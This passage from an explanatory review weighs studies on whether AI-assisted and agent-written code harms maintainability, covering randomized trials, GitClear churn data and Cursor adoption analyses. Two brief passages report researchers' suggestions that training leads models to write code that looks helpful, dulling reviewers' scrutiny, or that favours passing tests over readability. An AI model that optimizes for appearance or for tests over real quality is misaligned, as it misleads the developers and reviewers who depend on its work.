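In the second phase, the researchers randomly assigned each new developer one of these solutions to extend without AI. The first feature had added a time condition to the recipe search, and the second added a cost condition, so the new developers had to work directly on the earlier developers' code. Forty people extended AI-assisted code and 35 extended unassisted code. Because the assignment was random, a clear difference between the groups would have been evidence about the code.

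The researchers measured how long the second developer took and the state of the resulting program. One measure of the program's state was CodeHealth, a score from 1 to 10 that falls as code smells accumulate. CodeScene, where Borg works, sells the tool that calculates the score.

| Result of the second phase | AI-assisted start | Unassisted start | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median completion time | 136 min | 173 min | −37 min (−90 to +38) |
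| Average CodeHealth | 8.49 | 8.44 | +0.05 (−0.03 to +0.12) |
| Median test coverage | 70% | 70% | 0 points (−1 to +1) |
| Self-rated productivity (1–5) | 3.95 | 4.06 | −0.10 (−0.40 to +0.10) |

None of the differences is statistically significant. The p-value for completion time is 0.56, so a gap at least this large would appear more than half the time if the two kinds of code were equally easy to extend.

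AI seemed to help the first developers, whose median time was 30.7% shorter than that of developers working without it. This comparison is weaker than the randomized one because these developers chose whether to use AI. Still, the results show no sign that saving time this way made work harder for the developers who took over their code.

### How much difference could the experiment have missed?

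The absence of a clear difference doesn't prove that the two kinds of code are equally maintainable. The researchers had planned for at least 128 people in the second phase but got 75, which gave them only a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect and a 17% chance of detecting a small one.

They also ran a Bayesian analysis, which starts from an assumption about the likely effect and updates it with the data. It estimated that the next developer would be 12.6% faster on code by habitual AI users, but the plausible range ran from 46% faster to 33% slower. The probability of any speedup was 76% with a neutral starting assumption and under 40% with a pessimistic one. Because the result depends so much on the starting assumption, there isn't enough data to tell whether the next developer would be faster.

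The times are rough. Nearly half of the participants in the two phases took breaks, so the researchers often had to rely on people's own estimates of their working time. Some participants spent hours setting up Java or tidying code that the task didn't require them to touch, while others did the minimum. This variation would hide any modest effect of the code on the times.

CodeHealth is not very sensitive here either, because the researchers averaged it over the whole program of about 50 files. If a developer lowered the scores of four out of 50 equally long files by a full point, the average would fall by only 0.08. In the Bayesian analysis, CodeHealth was slightly higher, by 0.10 points, when the first developer was a habitual AI user, but the score measures code smells rather than developers' effort.

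Results for individual code smells were mixed. People who extended AI-assisted code made an already complex function worse in 55% of cases, compared with 31% for people who extended unassisted code. They were also more likely to add a long compound condition (18% versus 3%), but less likely to pass many separate numbers and pieces of text between functions (8% versus 26%).

In the first phase, 23% of the AI-assisted developers added duplicated code, compared with 11% of the others.

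### Agents extending agents' code

Borg and colleagues collected their data between October 2024 and January 2025, when most participants used GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT. No published trial appears to have randomly assigned people to extend code that an agent wrote on its own. In the closest substitute, agents maintain the code instead of people.

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, started from existing benchmarks of real repository problems. They removed the bodies of the functions involved in each problem and had an agent write new ones. They kept only the versions that restored the old behavior without already solving the problem. The same model then tried to solve each problem twice, once starting from the original human code and once from its own.

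Adding up their results for the 406 tasks that all four models shared gives these solve rates:

| Model | On human code | On its own code | Change in tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.7 | 52.2% | 42.6% | −39 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 53.2% | 47.0% | −25 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 53.4% | 47.3% | −25 |
| GPT-5 | 46.1% | 46.1% | 0 |

Three of the four models did worse on their own code than on human code. The totals are more reliable than some of the individual benchmark results, such as GPT-5's 12.5-point drop on FeatBench, which amounts to two of 16 tasks. Each model tried each task only once from each starting point, so luck decided some outcomes. Across all the models, 454 pairs of attempts had different results, and the human code was the better starting point in 64% of them.

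Complexity and the other standard static measures mostly failed to predict when the agents' code would cause trouble. Changes in input validation and error handling predicted it better. The agents' code may really be harder to maintain, but the human code also had two advantages. The final tests came from projects built on the human code, so they may depend on details of its behavior. The models may also have seen the human code and its later fix in training.

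It is uncertain whether such results apply to people. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) concludes that the principles that make code easier for people to maintain appear to help agents too. But a person may notice an odd error handler that an agent overlooks, or spend an hour working out a confusing layout that an agent reads in seconds.

### Why reviewers object when successors aren't slower

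METR's models worked alone and submitted their first attempt, whereas in Borg and colleagues' Java experiment, a developer chose what to keep. Of the 39 AI-assisted developers in that experiment, 12 used the assistant only "sometimes", and one participant described having to push the AI repeatedly towards better code. So faults that METR's maintainers would have seen may never have reached the second developer.

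The two studies also measured different things. A maintainer may reject a patch because it ignores a naming convention or repeats an existing helper function, though neither fault would add many minutes to the next change. Such faults matter more when hundreds accumulate in a project that people maintain for years. The Java experiment tested only one follow-up task in a small program, so it could not detect this cumulative effect. Task size doesn't explain the maintainers' objections, however, since the human fixes in METR's sample changed only about 17 lines on average.

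Finally, the results overlap when their uncertainty is taken into account. The Java experiment does not rule out that AI-assisted code slows the next developer by a third, and the maintainers in METR's study also rejected many human-written patches.

The difference between unreviewed and supervised code fits the deployment explanation, because a supervising developer may remove faults that a model would leave in. However, the two studies also used different models, languages and tasks, so the comparison is not a clean test. FrontierCode weakens the simplest version of the explanation, that models fall short only because they lack instructions. Its prompts include each project's written guidelines, and the best models still lose more than half of the available score, though bugs and unwritten expectations account for part of that loss.

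## Duplication and churn in commit histories

A project's commit history, the sequence of saved changes stored by a tool such as Git, records the code that developers keep, including AI-written code, and any later changes to it. Researchers have used these histories to check whether code has become more repetitive since AI tools arrived and whether developers now rewrite more of it soon after adding it. The most widely quoted figures come from GitClear, a company that sells software for analyzing commit histories.

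### How GitClear classifies changed lines

Harding and Kloster (2024), in *Coding on Copilot*, sort every meaningful changed line into one of six categories:

- added: a new line that isn't a small change to an existing one
- deleted: a line that a developer removes and doesn't restore for at least two weeks
- updated: an existing line with about three words or fewer changed
- moved: a line cut from one place and pasted unchanged into another file or function
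- copied: identical lines that appear in more than one file or function within a single commit
- find/replaced: the same piece of text replaced in at least three places

A line counts as churn if a developer pushes it to the shared repository and then reverts or substantially revises it within two weeks. Each churned line also belongs to one of the other categories, so the churn percentage overlaps with theirs.

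Moved lines are a proxy for reuse because programmers often have to move code before they can share it. If the billing software needs the function that finds duplicate entries in the mailing-list code, a careful programmer moves it to a shared file and calls it from both places, while a hurried one pastes a second copy into the billing software. GitClear records the first change as moved lines.

The categories capture this difference only roughly. Calling a function that is already in a shared file is also reuse, but it doesn't move any code. Rewriting a function while moving it counts as a deletion and an addition. If the hurried programmer copied a function written in an earlier commit, GitClear would count the pasted lines as added rather than copied, because the copied category covers only repetition within one commit. Harding and Kloster acknowledge this limit and guess that the true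 amount of copying might be twice what they measure.

### Copied and moved lines since 2021

GitClear's *AI Copilot Code Quality* (2025) covers 211 million lines changed from 2020 to 2024. Copied lines rose from 8.3% of changes in 2021 to 12.3% in 2024, according to the blogger Maric, while moved lines fell from about 25% to under 10%. In 2024 copied lines outnumbered moved ones for the first time. GitClear's October 2025 slides, *3 Ways to Sabotage Your Code With AI*, extend the series by a year. The table's figures for 2021 to 2023 are from Harding and Kloster.

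| Year | Copied | Moved | Churned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 8.4% | 24.8% | 3.6% |
| 2022 | 9.4% | 20.5% | 4.0% |
| 2023 | 10.5% | 16.9% | 5.5% |
| 2024 | 12.3% | under 10% | – |
| 2025 | 16.9% | 6.9% | 5.1% |

The churn column combines figures from two versions of the data. Churn in 2022 is 3.3% in the slides, not 4.0%, so the apparent fall from 2023 to 2025 may not be real. In the slides alone, churn rose by about 50% in three years.

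Harding and Kloster projected churn of 7.1% for 2024, and many articles repeated the warning that churn would double. The projection came from asking GPT-4 to fit a curve to two data points, too few to determine a curve. Churn was still well below that level in 2025, but copying rose and moving fell faster than they had projected.

GitClear's well-known finding that duplicated blocks of five or more lines became eight times as frequent during 2024 needs even more caution. LeadDev's *How AI generated code compounds technical debt* (2025) reports it, and *The Hidden Costs of Coding With Generative AI* (2026), an article hosted by MIT, still repeats it. But GitClear's own page for the same report is headlined "4x more code cloning", and GitClear's next report found a far smaller increase.

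That report, written with the software company GitKraken, analyzed 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026. LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) gives the main results. Repeated blocks of five or more lines rose 81%, and moved lines fell 70%. Changes to code more than a year old fell 74%, and new commits contained 35% fewer calls to other functions. The drop in calls is a more direct sign of declining reuse than the drop in moved lines. Code that suppresses errors, for example by catching them without dealing with the cause, became 47% more common.

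An eightfold rise in 2024 alone is hard to reconcile with an 81% rise over the whole period, so GitClear probably changed its definition or its sample. The newer report also found signs that the increases were leveling off. William Harding, GitClear's chief executive, told LeadDev that duplication had not increased as much as before and that churn had risen only somewhat.

### Did AI cause the trend?

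Harding and Kloster reported a correlation of 0.98 between churn and GitHub Copilot use, but they had only four yearly values and assumed the adoption rates: zero before 2022, 5% to 10% in 2022 and 30% in 2023. Almost anything that grew over those years would have correlated with churn about as well. Bowley points out in *Gitclear’s latest report indicates GenAI is having a negative impact* that technology companies also laid off many workers in this period, which could have left less time for tidying code.

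The sample also grew from 643 repositories in 2021 to 1,294 in 2023. If the new ones were younger projects, they had less old code to reorganize, which could have lowered the share of moved lines. In the raw counts that Harding and Kloster published, developers moved 9.04 million lines in both 2021 and 2023. The share of moved lines fell because the total number of changed lines grew by 46%. Per contributor, moved lines still fell by 19% and copied lines rose by 47%, but the decline in moving was smaller than the decline in its share of changed lines.

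The timing also casts doubt on the claim that AI drove the whole decline. The share of moved lines fell by 17% in relative terms between 2021 and 2022. If 10% of developers used Copilot in 2022 and wrote a typical amount of code, the share would have fallen by only about 10% even if they had moved no lines.

GitClear could not distinguish AI-written lines from human ones in its early reports. The 2026 report partly fixes this by identifying AI-assisted commits, which make up about a quarter of the total. But the share of changed lines that were moved fell by 70%, and developers probably moved less code in the other commits too. For the AI-assisted commits to produce that fall alone, they would have to hold 70% of all changed lines even if they contained no moved lines, which would make the average AI-assisted commit seven times as large as the average for the rest. Some of the other commits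 probably contain AI-written code that nobody labeled, and some of the decline probably has nothing to do with AI.

AI tools still plausibly contributed to the trend. SlopCodeBench's agents, working without humans, also repeated code more and more as their programs grew. Harding and Kloster offer an explanation based on the product's interface rather than the model: the assistants of 2023 suggested code to add but never code to move, update or delete. Coding agents don't have this limitation, since they can edit any file. But the share of moved lines kept falling in 2025 as agents spread, so the interface can't be the full explanation.

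### Output and churn among heavy AI users

*AI Coding Tools Attract Top Performers* (Harding, 2026) uses usage data that GitClear collected directly from Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Claude Code. It covers 2,172 developer-weeks at commercial companies between September and December 2025, grouped by how heavily the developer used AI. It measures output mainly by Diff Delta, GitClear's score for the amount of substantive, lasting change to the code.

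The summary reports that heavier users produced 4 to 10 times as much as non-users and had 9 times the churn. Dividing 9 by 10 would suggest that they churned slightly less per unit of output, but those two numbers describe different groups. The ninefold churn belongs to "regular" users, whose output was about four times that of non-users. The tenfold output belongs to "power" users, whose churn was about 19 times as high. The correct division for regular users is

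relative churn per unit of output = churn multiple / output multiple = 9.4 / 4.2 ≈ 2.2

The weekly figures give similar results:

| Per week | Non-users | Regular users | Power users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diff Delta | 221 | 938 | 3,084 |
| Commits | 4.3 | 22.5 | 61 |
| Churned lines | 9 | 87 | 173 |
| Churned lines per 100 Diff Delta | 4.1 | 9.3 | 5.6 |
| Churned lines per commit | 2.1 | 3.9 | 2.8 |

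Per unit of output, regular users churned roughly twice as much as non-users, and power users about 40% more than non-users. Churn did not rise steadily with AI use, though Harding warns that the group of power users is small.

These ratios are reliable only if the output and churn figures come from the same people in the same weeks and use the same kind of average, since a median divided by a mean doesn't describe a typical developer. Group size also matters, because the 2,172 developer-weeks could come from as few as about 125 developers, and a handful of prolific ones could dominate the smallest group. The baseline is only nine churned lines a week, so rounding alone could put the regular users' multiple anywhere from 9.2 to 10.2. Diff Delta is a score for lasting change, not a count of lines, so the ratios don't give the percentage of code that developers rewrote.

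The groups also differ in ways that have little to do with AI. Harding says that senior engineers adopt the tools early, startups use them more than large companies do, and developers turn to AI in their busiest weeks. In GitClear's data, the median startup developer's output is 89% higher than that of a developer at a large company. The third difference is especially troublesome because the analysis groups weeks rather than people. Somebody who spends a week in meetings writes little code, has little use for AI and is counted as a non-user for that week.

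To reduce these differences, Harding compared developers with their own work in the same week of 2024. Regular users' output had risen by 25%, far less than the fourfold gap between them and non-users, so most of that gap evidently already existed in 2024. The same comparison for churn would show how much of the ninefold difference also existed then.

Harding also notes that churn can come from changing requirements, and suggests that senior developers are rewriting AI drafts heavily before anyone reviews them. Review times are consistent with this, since colleagues spent 3.1 times as long reviewing regular users' code, but output rose by more than that. Frequent commits may also increase measured churn by recording drafts that a slower programmer would have fixed before committing.

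Duplication, by contrast, was almost exactly proportional to output. Regular AI users copied 4.1 times as many lines as non-users, but no more per unit of work. This weakens the case that AI is responsible for the rising share of copied lines, and studies of projects before and after adoption haven't found a significant effect on duplication either. Harding attributes the lack of a difference to the heaviest users in 2025 being experienced enough to remove repeated code, and he predicted that duplication would vary more between groups once junior developers used AI heavily. Regular users also wrote four times as much test code, which often repeats the same setup from one test to the next.

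### GitClear's commercial interest

GitClear sells the kind of measurement that its reports recommend, and outsiders can't check most of the data in its 2024 report because about two thirds of it came from private companies. Harding replies that interested parties fund most research on AI and that GitClear reports benefits as readily as problems. The January 2026 analysis supports that reply, since it describes large gains and then offers other explanations for most of them. GitClear (2025), a set of notes on presenting the company's research, adds that the companies funding AI have no incentive to describe its long-term drawbacks.

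That may well be true, but GitClear still isn't neutral. It sells measurement, so it can profit from good or bad news that persuades managers to measure. Its best defense is publishing raw counts, as it did in 2024, because readers can use them to find weaknesses such as the unchanged number of moved lines.

### Functions that a project already has

Academic researchers have avoided some of these problems by studying pull requests that agents submitted openly. *More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for semantic clones, which are functions that do the same job but are written differently. Text comparison can find a function that a programmer has copied, because the two versions are nearly identical, but it misses the semantic clone that a model may write instead.

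Huang and colleagues first listed every function in the project before each pull request. A language model trained on code turned each function into a vector, a list of numbers, so that functions with similar purposes got vectors pointing in similar directions. Another tool removed functions that developers had only moved or renamed. The researchers then compared each new function f with every existing function g, using the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way:

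Max Redundancy Score = max over f of [ max over g of cos(v(f), v(g)) ]

If a pull request adds three functions whose closest matches score 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, the pull request scores 0.7. The researchers chose the maximum because one heavily duplicated function is enough to cause trouble later.

They applied this measure to 617 pull requests in crewAI, an open-source Python project for building teams of AI agents. Agents' pull requests averaged 0.287, 1.87 times the human average of 0.153. Standard measures hardly differed between the two groups. Across a larger set of Python projects, only 11 of about 22,300 file changes added very complex code, and agents made five of those 11.

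The gap is large, but the score is biased upwards for bigger pull requests. If a developer submitted the three functions above separately, the scores would average 0.43 instead of 0.7 for the same code. Huang and colleagues also don't explain how they score a pull request that adds no functions. If such pull requests count as zero, agents would get a higher average just by adding functions more often. Similar vectors don't prove duplication either, since functions in one project often resemble each other for good reasons, such as a shared pattern for connecting to outside services. The results also come from a single repository.

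The researchers also used a language model to classify the emotions in review comments. Most comments were neutral. Comments on agents' pull requests contained more joy and sadness, while comments on human pull requests contained more anger, disgust, fear and surprise. Huang and colleagues conclude that plausible-looking code makes reviewers less vigilant and lets duplication accumulate unnoticed. They suggest that training on human preferences may be partly responsible, because it teaches models to produce code that looks helpful.

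This conclusion goes further than the evidence. The comments came from many Python projects and the redundancy scores only from crewAI, so the study doesn't show that reviewers reacted mildly to the redundant pull requests. People may also see no point in getting angry at a program. A reviewer can calmly ask for a duplicate to be removed, and the emotion model would label the comment neutral. Counting how often reviewers mentioned duplication would have tested the claim better.

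*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) found only weak support for the idea that agents rewrite existing functions because they read only part of a large project. If this is the reason, reviewers should point to code outside the change more often as projects grow, and the increase should be steeper for agents' pull requests than for human ones. The support for this pattern depended on the choice of statistical model, and comments on human pull requests also pointed outside the change more often in larger projects. Many of the agent-written pull requests came from developers' own accounts, so a person may have supplied the knowledge that the agent lacked.

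### Follow-up changes to merged code

Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, examined 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents and 4,027 by humans, submitted between December 2024 and July 2025. For each merged pull request, the study counted later commits to its most-changed file over 90 days:

churn = 100 × (follow-up commits) / (changed lines)

None of the five agents had a higher rate of follow-up commits, relative to lines changed, than the human contributors. Claude Code's median rate was 0.5, against 5.3 for humans, but its pull requests were far larger, with a median of 495 changed lines compared with 52. Dividing the same number of follow-up commits by 495 instead of 52 would lower a rate of 5.3 to about 0.6, so size alone could account for nearly all of the difference. The unadjusted counts are more informative. Files that Copilot's agent had changed received fewer later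 commits than files that humans had changed, and the differences for Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex were negligible.

Within 90 days, developers had reverted 11.5% of merged pull requests written by humans, 6.1% of those by Codex and 14.5% of those by Devin. The rates for the other three agents were close to the human rate. Codex's rate may be lower because users gave it easier tasks. The study identified reverts from commit messages, so it missed any that the messages didn't mention.

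Kraishan concludes that the predicted explosion in churn has not appeared, at least in public GitHub projects with more than 100 stars. This is compatible with GitClear's finding of higher churn among AI users, because GitClear's measure can include rewriting before review, while Kraishan counts only changes after a merge. Developers may rewrite a lot of AI-written code before merging it, and the merged version may then need no more follow-up than human-written code.

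## Projects before and after adopting AI tools

Commit histories show how code has changed since AI tools arrived, but many other things changed over the same years. To isolate the tools' effect, researchers have compared projects that adopted one with similar projects that did not. After adoption, projects usually had more warnings and greater total complexity, though much of the increase may come from the projects growing faster.

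### Difference-in-differences

Difference-in-differences compares the change in a group that adopted something with the change in a similar group that did not. Suppose two groups of projects have these average numbers of static-analysis warnings before and after the first group starts using an AI tool:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 200 | 312 |
| Non-adopters | 150 | 180 |

The adopters gained 112 warnings and the non-adopters gained 30, so the estimated effect of adopting the tool is the difference, 82 warnings.

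Software projects vary enormously in size, so researchers usually compare proportions instead. The non-adopters' warnings grew by 20%. The same growth would have taken the adopters from 200 to 240, and their actual figure of 312 is 30% higher than that. Taking logarithms before subtracting gives the same answer:

ln(312 / 200) − ln(180 / 150) = 0.4447 − 0.1823 = 0.2624

100 × (e^0.2624 − 1) = 30%

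The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the tool the adopters would have changed in the same proportion as the non-adopters. The two groups can start at different levels. If the adopters had just begun work on a major feature, their warnings might have grown by 40% anyway, to 280, and the tool's true effect would be only 11%. Researchers check whether the groups followed parallel trends before adoption, but this check can't detect another change that happened when the tool arrived.

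### How the Cursor study chose its projects

He, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, applied this method to Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. Cursor users can save instructions for the agent in a file in the project. The researchers searched GitHub for such files and used the date of the first commit that touched one as the adoption date. They kept the 806 repositories with at least ten stars. These had adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025. Most were small, and the medians across the sample were three contributors and 51 stars.

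For comparison, they selected 1,380 repositories that did not adopt Cursor during the study. They estimated each repository's probability of adopting Cursor in a given month from its age and its activity in each of the previous six months. They then matched each adopter with three repositories that had similar probabilities and the same main programming language.

The match was acceptable by the usual statistical standard but far from exact. Before adoption, the adopters averaged 1,076 pull requests, while the matched repositories averaged 266. Difference-in-differences allows for a constant gap, but busier projects may grow differently.

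The researchers used the analysis tool SonarQube to measure warnings, duplication and cognitive complexity every month from January 2024 to August 2025. Their main models include 801 adopters and 1,172 comparison repositories.

Because projects adopted Cursor at different times, a simple regression can end up comparing late adopters with early ones whose code Cursor has already affected. He and colleagues avoided this with an imputation estimator, which works in three steps:

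1. Take only the months without Cursor, from both groups. Fit a model that predicts each outcome from the repository's usual level, the calendar month and characteristics such as age, number of contributors and lines of code.
2. Use the model to predict what each adopter's outcome would have been in the months after adoption if it had not adopted.
3. Subtract these predictions from the actual outcomes and average the differences.

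### What changed after adoption

All the outcomes are logarithms, so the estimates convert to percentages as in the example above. The intervals below follow from the published standard errors.

| Outcome | Logged estimate | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | 0.026 | +3% | −6% to +12% |
| Lines added | 0.251 | +29% | +4% to +58% |
| Warnings | 0.264 | +30% | +18% to +44% |
| Share of lines duplicated | 0.068 | +7% | −2% to +17% |
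| Cognitive complexity | 0.348 | +42% | +27% to +57% |

The 7% rise in duplication is relative, equivalent to going from 10% of lines to 10.7%, and it isn't statistically significant. This gives little support to the idea that AI tools caused the steep rise in copying that GitClear reported.

The extra output came almost entirely in the first two months. Adopters added three to five times as many lines as expected in the first month, then returned to about their normal pace. Warnings and complexity stayed high, partly because they are running totals, while lines added are counted separately each month. If a team stopped using Cursor after two months, the warnings from those months would remain until somebody fixed them.

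He and colleagues classified 195,010 warnings from the adopters by type. New warnings about naming rose from 12.2 to 33.5 per repository per month, and those about leftovers, such as unused variables and commented-out code, rose from 6.6 to 22.7. Logic errors increased much less, from 7.6 to 9.7, and warnings about outdated functions fell from 17.8 to 13.4. Most of the new warnings therefore concern maintainability rather than bugs. This sample has no comparison group, so ordinary growth may explain some of the increases.

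### Larger codebases or more complex code

The complexity figure is a total for the whole codebase, so it rises whenever a project grows. To separate the effect of growth from that of more complex code, He and colleagues fitted a second model:

log complexity = repository level + month effect + ρ × (last month's log complexity) + β × (Cursor adopted) + γ × (log lines added) + other characteristics

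β is the effect of Cursor on projects that add code at the same pace. Growth can make a project more complex, but complexity can also slow its growth. To isolate the effect of growth on complexity, the researchers used the variation in lines added that could be predicted from earlier months' values.

They concluded that a large part of the increase in warnings came from faster growth. Projects that grew as quickly without Cursor might have accumulated about as many warnings. However, complexity still increased by 9.0% after they adjusted for growth.

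If the results of the two models could simply be combined, the 42% rise in complexity would split as follows:

1.30 (growth) × 1.09 (extra complexity) = 1.42

In a project with a total complexity of 1,000, growth would raise the total to 1,300, and the extra complexity would raise it further to about 1,417. On this reading, most of the debt comes from volume, as the deployment explanation predicts, and a smaller part comes from code that is more complex for its size. He and colleagues suggest that training may contribute to the smaller part by putting passing tests ahead of readability, but they didn't test this, and careless review could have the same effect.

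The split is approximate, and there are two reasons to think 9% is too low. First, the model includes the previous month's complexity, so 9% is an immediate effect that can build up over time. If ρ were 0.5, for example, the logged effect would grow from 0.086 to 0.086 / (1 − 0.5) = 0.172, or 19%. Second, the researchers also list lines of code among the characteristics in the first model, so the 42% may already exclude some of the complexity that comes from a larger codebase.

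### How much technical debt slows later work

He and colleagues also estimated how warnings and complexity affect the number of lines that developers add in the following month. They write that doubling complexity reduces lines added by 64.5%, and that doubling warnings reduces them by 50.3%. Both figures appear to result from dropping a minus sign. With both variables in logarithms, the coefficient for complexity is about −0.72, which gives

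2^(−0.72) = 0.61, a fall of 39%

Without the minus sign, 2^0.72 is about 1.65, which would explain the published 64.5%. With the sign corrected, doubling warnings corresponds to a fall of about a third.

At the corrected rate, a 42% rise in complexity would reduce the lines added by about 22%. That reduction is substantial but too small to explain why the early burst of output disappeared. The researchers estimate that complexity would have to rise by 328% to cancel the early gain. They suspect that many developers also used Cursor eagerly at first, became frustrated and then used it less, but they had no data on usage.

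### Different estimators, different results

In an appendix, He and colleagues repeated the analysis with two other estimators:

| Outcome | Imputation | Two-way fixed effects | Callaway–Sant'Anna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines added | +29% | +83% | +54% |
| Warnings | +30% | +18% | −10% |
| Cognitive complexity | +42% | +26% | −4% |

Two-way fixed effects, a simple regression, can compare late adopters with early ones. The Callaway–Sant'Anna estimator calculates a separate effect for each month's adopters and then averages the results. With this method, the increases in warnings and complexity become small decreases that are not statistically significant.

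He and colleagues point out that many of the monthly groups contain fewer than 100 repositories, which makes this estimator imprecise. But imprecision can't fully explain the disagreement, because the upper ends of the estimator's 95% intervals, about +14% for warnings and +20% for complexity, are well below the main estimates.

Callaway–Sant'Anna also adjusts only for project characteristics from before adoption, while the other two estimators adjust for current ones as well, including the number of lines. If Cursor raised complexity mainly by making codebases larger, the Callaway–Sant'Anna estimate should be higher, because it would include the complexity that came from growth. Instead, it is about zero. The researchers can't resolve the disagreement and advise caution about the quality results. The increase in lines added is more certain, since all three estimators agree on it.

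### Agents in projects with and without earlier AI tools

*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, January 2026) extended the method to agents that submit whole pull requests, such as Claude Code, Codex and Devin. It dated adoption from a project's first agent-written pull request and included only projects with at least ten such pull requests, which excluded those that had barely tried an agent.

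They also split the adopters by earlier AI use. They found no trace of an AI code editor in 401 repositories. Another 117 had configuration files for one, such as Cursor or GitHub Copilot, before they adopted their first agent. Asterisks mark statistically significant changes.

| Outcome | No earlier AI editor | Earlier AI editor |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +36%* | +3% |
| Lines added | +77%* | −6% |
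| Share of lines duplicated | +8% | −1% |
| Share of lines with comments | +4% | +22%* |
| Warnings | +18%* | +19% |
| Cognitive complexity | +35%* | +43%* |

According to the paper's summary, warnings rose by about 18% and complexity by about 39% whether or not a project had used AI before. Those figures are averages of the results for the two groups. For projects that had used an AI editor earlier, the 95% interval for warnings runs from −5% to +49%, so the increase in that group is uncertain.

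In projects new to AI, the gain in output lasted longer than in the Cursor study. Lines added more than tripled in the first month and were still at least 49% above the expected level six months later. In projects that already used AI, commits rose briefly, then declined. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that these projects had already gained what they could from AI. They were also larger and more popular, which may have made it harder to merge agents' changes quickly.

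In projects with an earlier AI editor, complexity rose by 43% although developers added no more code than expected, so code volume doesn't easily explain the increase. Agents may have written more complex code or made existing code more complex, but they can't be responsible for all of the increase, because complexity was already significantly higher than expected two months before the first agent-written pull request. Earlier AI tools may have contributed, or the comparison projects may have been a poor match, since there were only 73 of them. Agarwal and colleagues describe the differences before adoption as concerning.

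### Projects with written instructions for AI

Average effects can hide differences between teams. Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Pages of Markdown*, divided the same adopters according to whether the repository contained instructions or settings for AI tools, such as coding rules. Among projects with no earlier AI editor, they found:

| Outcome | No instructions | Instructions |
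|---|---|---|
| Lines added | +48% | +69% |
| Warnings | +24% | +14% |
| Cognitive complexity | +53% | +27% |

Projects with instructions for the agents added more code than projects without them, but their complexity increased less, so the amount of added code can't explain the difference in complexity. The deployment explanation predicts this result if the instructions made the agents write simpler code.

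However, the evidence for a difference is weak. The logged complexity estimates, 0.423 and 0.236, differ by 0.187. If the two estimates are roughly independent, the standard error of that difference is about 0.14, so chance could easily produce a gap this large.

Instructions also weren't randomly assigned. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues note that teams that write instructions may also review code more strictly or use better models. Among the projects in the table that had instructions, only 3.8% had added them before the month they adopted the agent, and some teams may have written them in response to poor code.

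The new analysis also doesn't fully match the original. It found that duplication rose significantly, by 15% in projects without instructions and 14% in projects with them, while the original estimate for all projects with no earlier AI editor was an 8% increase that wasn't significant. An estimate for the two groups combined would normally fall between their separate estimates, so something besides the split probably changed.

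### Rework and review by experienced developers

Teams chose whether to adopt Cursor or an agent, so the projects that did may have differed in other ways from those that didn't. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) largely avoids this problem by relying on GitHub's choice of which programming languages Copilot would support. Copilot's June 2021 preview officially supported five, including Python and JavaScript. The study compares 1,660 Microsoft-owned repositories written mainly in those languages with 1,095 written in others, such as C# and Java.

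In the supported languages, lines added rose by 17.7% and pull requests by 4.3% relative to the comparison group. Rework, measured as the number of commits that developers added to a pull request after submitting it, rose by 2.4% for a given number of pull requests.

A revision made before merging can prevent technical debt by fixing a problem before it enters the project. The small 2.4% increase in rework, which Xu and colleagues interpret as technical debt, is therefore better evidence of extra work during review than of worse code afterwards.

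The researchers also followed 1,699 individual contributors. They call the quarter who had made the most commits before Copilot core contributors. This group made 19% fewer commits afterwards and reviewed 6.5% more pull requests, about ten more a year each. The least active quarter made 43.5% more commits. The researchers conclude that Copilot helped less experienced people contribute more and left the experts to check their work.

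The paper reports that core contributors' commits fell by 42.9% compared with those of other contributors, but the coefficient is −0.357, which corresponds to a fall of 30% (e^(−0.357) is 0.70). As with the Cursor figures, the published percentage comes from dropping the minus sign. The error doesn't affect the 19% fall in core contributors' commits relative to the comparison group.

The shift in commits may also be partly a statistical artifact. People selected for being unusually active in one period tend to be less active in the next, and unusually inactive people tend to become more active. The published equation doesn't account for how core contributors in the comparison languages changed, so it can't remove this effect. The artifact would not directly explain why core contributors reviewed more.

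If the shift in workload is real, it supports the deployment explanation, since overstretched reviewers miss more faults. But the study measured people's activity, not the structure of the merged code. Copilot in 2021 also used a much weaker model than today's agents do, and it mostly suggested short pieces of code.

### What adoption studies can't identify

These studies measure whole repositories and don't identify which lines AI wrote. Some of the added complexity may be in code that people wrote, perhaps in a hurry to keep up with faster colleagues. Tracing individual issues to the commits that introduced them can address this problem.

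The studies also can't identify exactly which projects used AI. A Cursor configuration file shows that somebody set up the tool, but not how much anybody used it, and many AI users leave no such file. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon et al., 2026) examined 128,018 GitHub projects in February 2026. It found files left by coding agents in 12.1% of the projects and traces only in the commits of another 11.5%, so a search for files alone would have missed about half of the adopters it detected. Some comparison projects in the Cursor study (He et al.) probably used AI as well, so the study describes its estimates as the effect of adding Cursor to ordinary practice, which already included ChatGPT and Copilot for many developers.

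The Cursor study couldn't identify which model wrote the code either, since users could choose among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The choice may matter a great deal, because Kraishan found that, on several measures, quality and maintenance outcomes differed more between agents than between agents and humans. An average over many models can't link a fault to how a company trained one of them, and companies have since replaced the models of 2024 and 2025.

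The researchers also don't know why each team adopted AI when it did. A team might start using Cursor because it is about to rewrite its product or has lost an experienced developer, and either event could make the code more complex even without the tool. Matching projects on past activity can't rule out these causes. The Copilot study is less exposed to this problem, but its results could reflect anything else that affected Python and JavaScript projects differently from C# and Java projects after June 2021.

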